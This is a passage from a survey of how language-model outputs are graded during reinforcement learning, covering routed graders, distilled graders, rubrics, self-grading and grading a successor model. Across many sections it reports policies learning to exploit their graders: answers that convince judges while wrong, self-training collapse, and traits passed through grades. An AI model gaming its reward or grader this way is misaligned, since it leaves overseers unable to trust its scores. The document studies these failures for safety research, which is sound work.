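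The reward model was trained on about 6,800 pairs of answers that people had compared. For each new pair, it predicts which answer is better and measures how far the pair is from anything in its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 chooses the better answer instead.

On RM-Bench, a test in which style often misleads graders, the reward model alone chose the better answer 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so grading that 44% took 53% as long as grading every pair with it.

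Speed can matter as much as price. One DeepSeek-R1 service handled 200 requests a minute, and at that rate 100 million grades would take 347 days.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with different shares of the comparisons going to DeepSeek-R1.

| Grading method | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 24.5% |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% |
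| Most uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% |

Routing helped, but the gains are small. Without a policy trained entirely on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts for comparison, we can't tell how much of the possible benefit routing achieved.

A policy could exploit this method by learning to write in a familiar style that the reward model confidently overrates, because those answers would rarely reach the strong grader. The correlation between the reward model's uncertainty and its accuracy was only about −0.2. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is below chance. Routing 44% of all pairs to the strong grader raised this to 65.3%, still well short of DeepSeek-R1's 78.9%.

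### Calling a model only when a rule rejects

Where an answer key exists, a rule can do most of the grading and costs almost nothing. When it errs, it usually rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 math answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and the models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

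These rejections waste rollouts as well as mislabeling them. Early in training, the rule marked every rollout incorrect in 50% of groups, while a language model did so in only 35%. The groups that account for the difference could have improved the policy but produced no update.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks an answer only after a rule-based checker has rejected it. It added 6% overhead to training and raised the average score on four math benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one Qwen policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, which Xu, Li and colleagues had built from questions with hard-to-check answers. Both policies gained one point on MATH. The researchers also built a version of TinyV that reasons before deciding but set it aside because it slowed training too much.

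A model that sees only rejected answers can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail, so it removes false negatives at the risk of adding false positives. Any wrong answer it accepts earns full reward. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. They describe a similar hybrid that added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. In the same research, a policy trained with a fine-tuned model checker began to exploit the checker at around step 450. The checker's size may also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues' policy reached a best score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

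Gupta and Joshi also cover two designs that give the model less influence over the reward. In one, the trainer sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small model, uses the results to estimate the false-negative rate, and adjusts all the updates for it. In a test where the rule rejected answers because of their format, this raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary rule errors, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The other design uses a model that scores individual reasoning steps. The policy exploited this model when the trainer used its scores as the reward, but not when the trainer used it only for groups in which every rollout had failed.

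### Training a small grader on a strong one's verdicts

*Distillation* means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The developer pays for the strong model's grades on a fixed set of examples, trains the small model on them, and then uses the small model to grade every rollout.

Liu, Yu and colleagues made their small graders this way. Judging by their reported training times, making one reasoning grader took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, plus the compute for GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. That is less than half the compute then needed to run the grader for a single policy, so distillation soon saves compute if the alternative is a much larger model.

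Whitehouse and colleagues found that a distilled grader can be better than the model it learned from. They collected answers to hard math problems from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy they wanted to train, had GPT-OSS-120B mark them right or wrong, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen grader on 18,774 of the results. Policies trained with this grader did better than those trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and better than those whose grader had learned from another model's answers. They averaged 43.4% on five math benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for policies trained with a conventional reward model.

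The Qwen model is smaller than GPT-OSS-120B but may not be cheaper to run, because it uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each token, while GPT-OSS-120B uses only a fraction of its own. Training the Qwen model also took 128 H200 processors, and it was still nearly 19 times the size of the policy it graded. Whitehouse and colleagues consider a large difference in capability between grader and policy essential, which a developer can't arrange when training its strongest model.

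A small grader distilled from a strong one can inherit its blind spots, as Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning graders may have done. It also learns from answers the policy wrote before training, so as the policy's answers change, the grader has to judge text unlike its examples. The developer may then need to buy new verdicts from the strong grader and retrain the small one.

### Having a strong model write the rubrics

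A strong model can also write a rubric once per prompt for a cheap grader to apply, instead of grading every rollout itself. Suppose Fable reads 2,000 tokens and writes a 1,000-token rubric, which costs 5.6 cents. If training makes five passes through the prompts with 16 rollouts each time, the rubric is used for 80 grades and adds 0.07 cents to each. If Flash applies the rubric, each grade costs 0.13 cents in total, about 1/28 of the cost of grading with Fable.

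Gunjal and colleagues tested how much rubrics help graders of different sizes. They took answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts that medical practitioners had approved and made a deliberately worse copy of each answer. Graders of every size preferred the original more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest gained the most. Using one general rubric for every prompt would save writing, but policies trained that way did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics.

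A rubric still leaves the cheap grader to decide whether each criterion is met, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement with that model from 41.7 to 60.9 before any fine-tuning. Policies still learned to exploit the 14-billion-parameter grader after fine-tuning, even though its agreement reached 89.7 with rubrics, slightly above the 89.3 of the 8-billion-parameter grader that reasoned at length.

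## Experiments in which a model grades itself

Routing, distillation and purchased rubrics all depend on a stronger model, which the developer of the most capable model doesn't have. People may not be able to supply answers either. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that reaching superhuman performance will require training on problems that people may not know how to solve. The remaining option is self-grading, in which the policy learns from scores that it or a copy of it assigns.

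### The self-grading loop

Each round goes through the usual steps of answering, grading and updating, and the updated model starts the next round. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trace their method to Meta's *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model compared its own answers and then learned from the comparisons through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

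Later versions differ mainly in how the model judges:

- **Written verdicts.** The model reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct.
- **Majority votes.** The trainer treats the most common final answer among the rollouts as correct and rewards every rollout that agrees with it.
- **Confidence.** The trainer rewards answers that the model considers likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

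The grader can be a frozen copy of the starting model or the current policy. If it is the current policy, training changes the grader along with the answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns that models may gain control over their rewards as they take over their own evaluation. But freezing the grader isn't clearly safer. Gupta and Joshi describe a confidence reward that a policy exploited near step 100 when the scorer was frozen, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for 150 steps. In other studies, scorers that changed with the policy collapsed in longer runs.

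### What a model can learn from its own verdicts

Self-grading adds no outside information, so it can help only if the model's judgments contain something that its answers don't. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this with the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much the average quality of a model's answers improves when they are weighted by the model's own judgments.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 27 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, both J and the gap would be zero. The model therefore has to accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but it doesn't need to know the answer to every question it judges. Its answers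 also have to vary, because a judge can't select among identical answers.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests that a model can recognize good answers it rarely writes because it has hidden knowledge. The model may rate good answers highly, but finding a highly rated answer can take a long search through possible texts. Training can do some of this search in advance by making the model more likely to write answers it already rates highly. The paper calls this *sharpening*.

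He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what sharpening does under a majority-vote reward. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, a full update gives

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% of rollouts rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. As long as the majority answer doesn't change, the policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start.

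Sharpening a model toward its most common answer helps only where that answer is right. Suppose the right answer to one problem is the most common, appearing in 40% of rollouts. On a second problem, the right answer appears in 35% and a wrong answer in 40%. Sharpening takes accuracy on the first problem to 100% and on the second to zero, so average accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50% even though the policy can no longer solve the second problem. He et al. trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 math problems, using a confidence reward. The model's default answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

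### Early gains

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, without using the answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer (the majority vote) became the label. Training used 32 of the solutions. Accuracy on the same 30 problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

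At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so when the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers still differed from it and correctly received a reward of zero.

The 92% makes the reward look better than it was. Suppose 10 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, 5 give the right answer, and 49 give other wrong answers. Those 49 correctly get a reward of zero, so 77% of the rewards are right. But the 10 wrong solutions get a reward of 1 and the 5 right ones get zero, so the update on that problem makes the winning wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

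The improvement must therefore come from problems where the majority vote was right and from habits that carry over between problems. Evidence that habits carry over comes from He and colleagues, who trained a policy on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong and still saw it improve on AIME 2024. One such habit may be finishing within the token limit. In Zuo and colleagues' tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average length of solutions to the easiest MATH-500 problems fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 after training. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the trained model probably ran out of space less often.

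On AMC, another competition set, the small model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote, so sharpening each problem separately can't explain all the gains. The model's majority votes became more accurate as it improved.

Gupta and Joshi caution that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the AIME 2024 problems before. This concern applies less to Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Training on GPQA's science questions lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 29.1% to 27.7%.

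Simonds and colleagues improved a policy by training it on written verdicts from a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target, self-grading produced an improvement of roughly 20%, about the same as grading by a program that checked the arithmetic. This result depended on the judge's instructions, as the policy learned to exploit three of the four versions they tried.

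They then had the model write its own practice integrals, solve them and judge the solutions. It reached 43% on a qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a gain of 8% over the starting model. In another run, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, graded a policy that improved from 50% to 67%. The exam has only 20 problems, but the result is some evidence that a policy can learn from a grader that is worse at the task. It also fits the claim that checking is easier than producing, since anyone who can differentiate can check an integral.

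### Collapse in longer runs

A majority vote measures only agreement among answers, and a policy can increase agreement without getting more answers right. The vote provides no check on correctness comparable to differentiating the answer to an integration problem.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems, using the majority vote among the model's own answers as the reference for the reward. At first the model improved as fast as one trained on the true answers. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed. After that, it wrote what looked like random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

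He and colleagues compared five rewards based on votes or confidence and tuned each one, but even their most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

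More votes made the policy collapse sooner. With 32 rollouts per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the most common answer more reliably, which speeds up sharpening whether or not that answer is right. Qwen3-4B also collapsed earlier than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

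The number of training problems made the most difference. Over 600 steps, policies trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues think a policy can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much else. This may be why Zuo and colleagues' runs on small test sets did not collapse, but a developer who wants a generally better model needs far more than 128 problems.

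Average accuracy can also hide the damage from self-training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems after self-training and newly solved only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy falls on some problems, and attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at peak accuracy, which a developer can find with a small set of trusted labels.

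### Errors that convince other judges

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a written verdict, which lets the judge examine the reasoning, is safer than a vote. The experiment used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning, which held its accuracy near 20%.

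Zhou then had the model answer and judge 1,319 new questions, and compared the final answers with an answer key withheld from both the policy and the judge. Over three training runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose on average from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

In the run that Zhou analyzed most closely, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. It still accepted about 96% of correct answers, so J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The new false positives were shorter on average than the old ones and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

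As a control, Zhou trained another policy with the answer key as the reward. The judge's ratings did not rise relative to true accuracy, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. However, accuracy rose by only about three points, so no reward could have produced much real improvement in such a short run.

Zhou also showed the self-graded policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge accepted.

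| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy had learned to make errors that look right to language models in general. Using the three-model panel as the training reward raised the panel's unanimous false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

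Self-grading doesn't always inflate the pass rate. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which graded its own answers more strictly.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou derives a limit on how far a judge's pass rate can exceed the truth. If a is the share of answers that are right, then

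pass rate = a × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) × false-positive rate

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no right one. The false-positive rate is then 1 and the false-negative rate is 0, so

gap ≤ 1 − a

The limit holds for any grader because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The experiments also show how close training comes to that limit.

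| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, math, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, math, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Self-grading is least risky on tasks the model has nearly mastered, because the model gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept. But a developer training its strongest model has the most to gain on tasks the model often gets wrong, where the judge could accept many more wrong answers.

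### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer worked about equally well, and under that condition the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

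A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. It can't do that more often than it makes mistakes at all, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The 71.9% under the earlier instructions was about ten times that, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently of the answer it was shown.

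Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge solving problems without seeing the policy's answers, but extra computation may explain part of it. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the Gemma experiments the independent judge could reason at length and write up to 2,048.

Zhou also used this kind of judge, with the policy's answers hidden, as the training reward for Qwen3-4B. Over three short runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

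The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In a test without training, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written for each coding problem. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, answering first reduced the gap between its pass rate and the true test results from 0.378 to 0.227. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, answering first raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because the solutions it wrote before judging were mostly wrong.

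Self-grading is seriously limited when the judge has to answer the problem first. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of problems on which the same model, as the policy, scored about 20%, largely because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. A developer training its strongest model would let both reason, so a judge copied from the policy would solve no more problems than the policy does. An answer's chance of passing would then equal the share of the model's own attempts that reach it. If 35% of attempts are right and 40% share one wrong answer, the wrong answer would pass more often than the right one. The judge's verdict would become a kind of majority vote, and longer training would probably reinforce such mistakes. Zhou's two-round experiments were too short to test this.

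### Essays and research

Zhou's policies had at most 14 billion parameters, the strongest effects appeared with reasoning turned off, and nearly every task had one checkable answer. Larger models that reason will make fewer mistakes on problems like these, but the mistakes they do make may be more convincing.

Two good essays on the same question can be worded differently, so a judge can't grade an essay by checking whether it matches its own. Zhou suggests that the judge instead write a rubric before reading the essay, listing the points it should cover and the facts it should get right, so that the essay can't influence the standard. A convincing essay could still get credit for criteria it didn't meet, and the rubric would miss false claims that the judge hadn't anticipated. These are the usual weaknesses of rubrics, and they also remain when DeepSeek-V4 grades its own work.

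Research is even harder to grade, because a judge that had to answer first would need to do the research itself, and it would reject any correct discovery it had failed to make. When a result has a testable consequence, the judge could avoid this problem by choosing the test before seeing the result. Other research has no answer key to use as a hidden check. If the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, the developer would need trusted expert labels to learn whether the research had improved or only become more convincing.

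## Grading a successor: tests with newer models and developers' reports

A developer can use a finished model as the grader while training the next one, its *successor*. When reinforcement learning starts, the successor may be about as capable as the grader or somewhat less so. If training works, it ends up more capable than the grader.

A finished model used as the grader stays frozen, whereas a policy that scores its own answers changes as it trains. The finished model's standards can't change during training, but the policy's answers move increasingly far from anything the grader has seen. If the finished model comes from a separate pretraining run, it also has somewhat different knowledge from the policy and makes somewhat different mistakes, unlike a frozen copy of the policy.

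Christiano argues that the danger in informed oversight comes late in training. Early on, the grader probably has most of the information the policy has about the quality of its answers. Once the policy becomes more capable than the grader, training can start to reward flaws the grader fails to detect. Amplification would use many cooperating copies of the old model to keep the grader more capable than the policy, but ordinary training usually relies on one copy with a limited number of tokens.

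Grading a successor can go wrong in four ways. The successor can surpass the grader and make mistakes too subtle for the grader to find. The two models can make the same mistakes from the start. The grader can give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, whatever their quality. It can also pass its own flaws on to a model that didn't have them. Researchers have tested all four, though mostly on fixed sets of answers or with very small policies.

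### Mistakes the grader can't see

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models answer thousands of questions and then check one another's answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B, the grader mentioned earlier, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 is the generation after Qwen2.5, so this is a real case of an older model judging its developer's newer one. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer.

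J is the share of wrong answers the grader rejects minus the share of right answers it rejects, so it can't be higher than the share of wrong answers rejected. For this grader, J was at most 0.68 on the weak model's answers and 0.17 on the newer model's. If the grader rejected no right answers, the learning signal from random errors would be a quarter as strong with the newer model.

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which hides part of the problem. Suppose the weak model is right 20% of the time and the strong one 60%, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers from each.

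| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 19 | 57 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26 | 33 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 43% | 63% |

The grader's selection raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for the weak model but by only 3 for the strong one, so the grader barely separates the strong model's good answers from its bad ones. A developer who looked only at accepted answers would miss this, because the strong model's accepted answers are still better than the weak model's.

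The reason seems to be that weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models tend to make one early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution reads well even though the answer is wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when the models reasoned at length and when they used a much larger checker, Qwen3-235B.

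Paying for a stronger grader may help least when the models being graded are strong or the problems are hard, which is when a developer most needs a better grader. GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B as a checker shrank as the models they were checking improved. On hard math problems, balanced accuracy soon levelled off at about 0.65 as checkers became more capable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so 0.65 corresponds to a J of 0.3.

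Gupta and Joshi also report from the same research that a checker without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Checkers often work out their own solution to compare with the answer, and on hard problems that solution is often wrong.

A developer could train the old grader to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such training works on newer models' answers. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of competition math problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Judges had to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same model, one right and one wrong, shown in both orders. The researchers trained each of three judge models in three ways on the older group's answers.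 All nine resulting judges did worse on the newer group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Retraining from scratch on the newer answers recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points. Updating an existing judge with newer answers also reduced the drop, from 3.2 points to 0.8 for the judge built on Mistral-24B. For some judges, questions they hadn't seen in training caused larger losses than new answers did, up to 10.2 points. A developer who changes both the policy and the prompts between generations should probably expect both kinds of loss.

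These drops are much smaller than the fall from 68% to 17%. The gap between the two groups of models is narrower, and the task is easier, because a judge that knows only one of two answers is wrong just has to pick the worse one. A grader in reinforcement learning usually has no such guarantee, because every rollout in a group may be wrong.

Neither study trained a policy against the judge. Gupta and Joshi say nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far fixed tests understate the exploitable errors a policy finds. They also treat the decline as only a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer, which is a reason to keep using answer keys wherever they exist.

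### Mistakes the models share

A developer might add graders from other companies to cover the old model's blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

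If nine judges make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is far more accurate than any one of them. Kohli used a standard formula to convert the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. By the same formula, a panel of three such judges, the size Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference grader, is equivalent to about 1.7 votes.

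All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped.

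Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers, a task much closer to what a grader does in training.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how much more often two models agreed than their accuracies alone would predict, counting two wrong answers as agreement only if the models chose the same wrong option. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, so the trend may have changed, but Kohli's later results give no sign that capable models'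 mistakes have become independent.

A finished model and its successor probably have more in common than two models from different developers, because a company tends to reuse its data and training methods. Grading with a panel of the company's earlier models would not fix that.

### A preference for familiar answers

Graders may also favor answers that resemble their own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria prevent this. They calculated

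self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own answers ÷ false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no bias. In the coding test, each criterion was whether a program passed a unit test, so the researchers could check every verdict by running the program. In the medical test, which used HealthBench, they compared each verdict with the majority verdict of a five-model panel.

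| Judge | Ratio, coding | Ratio, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own programs. The medical ratios for the other four judges are probably too low, because the panel that defined the right answer included all four.

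The coding result may not show a preference. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program is likely to misunderstand it again when judging the program, so the ratio would be high even if the model didn't favor its own style. A developer might reduce a preference for style by rewording the rubric, but that won't correct a misunderstanding.

A successor isn't the same model as its grader, so tests within model families are more relevant. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers written by smaller members of those families. For each family's answers, they compared the support from the related judge with the support from the other three. They didn't just check whether each judge supported its own family more than the others, because a fair judge would also do that if its family wrote the best answers.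 Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this. On average, the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to other answers, and accounting for that reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a cause. In medical comparisons, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias, which also suggests that judges respond to the text rather than the model's name.

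Other tests found less favoritism. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern. The bias appears to depend on the models and the task.

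Most of these studies are about ranking competing models, but a grader's favoritism affects training differently. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus they all get for sounding familiar cancels out. But if some rollouts in the group sound more like the old model than others and score higher for it, training pulls the successor toward the old model's habits. A developer could check whether the probability the grader assigns to a rollout predicts its score after controlling for quality with trusted labels.

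### Traits that travel through grades

A grader's visible biases, such as favoring flattery, can spread to any policy it trains. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a less visible route, called *subliminal learning*.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the basic experiment. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a student model on them. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

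The effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by adjusting a small added component and leaving the original parameters alone, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also depended on the surrounding text. One Qwen student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and 13.0% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

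A teacher model can pass on a skill this way, as well as a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student built on the same base model by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model did not improve. Cloud and colleagues had also found no transfer between different base models.

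In these experiments the teacher wrote the training text, whereas a grader supplies only scores. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues therefore had a neutral student write the number lists and a judge choose between them (*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, 2026). The judge preferred the lists that became most probable when its instructions said it loved a certain animal. Training on those choices made the student favor the animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it favor the animal less, even though each choice conveyed only one bit.

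Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, went on to test GRPO itself. Their student models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, with eight lists in each group. The judge was the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal, and its score for each list was the probability it assigned to that list. The researchers paired each run with another that differed only in the judge's preferred animal, to separate the effect of that preference from the other effects of training.

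After 80 steps, the student's preference had moved in the judge's direction in 17 of 48 settings, by Kim and Choi's main statistical test. They could sometimes trace how the preference was passed on, because judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or slightly favored larger or smaller numbers. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between the twin judges.

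The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again with students that wrote only meaningless lists. By the last step, the students' preferences had clearly shifted toward the judge's in four of twelve settings and away from them in two.

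The most useful finding for a developer choosing a grader is that the researchers detected no transfer when they changed the judge's base model. This held in every setting with a judge from another model family, and also with larger judges, including one from the student's own family. A successor with its own pretraining run may therefore be fairly safe from this hidden transfer, but one made by further training the grader's base model may not be. The experiments used tiny models and a reward based on probabilities, so they don't establish how a large grader that writes out its verdicts would behave.

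### What weak supervisors can still teach

A successor doesn't necessarily inherit its grader's mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from small ones and found that the large models often became more accurate than their supervisors. They called this *weak-to-strong generalization*, and argued that it happens because the large models already have the relevant knowledge and imperfect labels are enough to bring it out.

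Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, using supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

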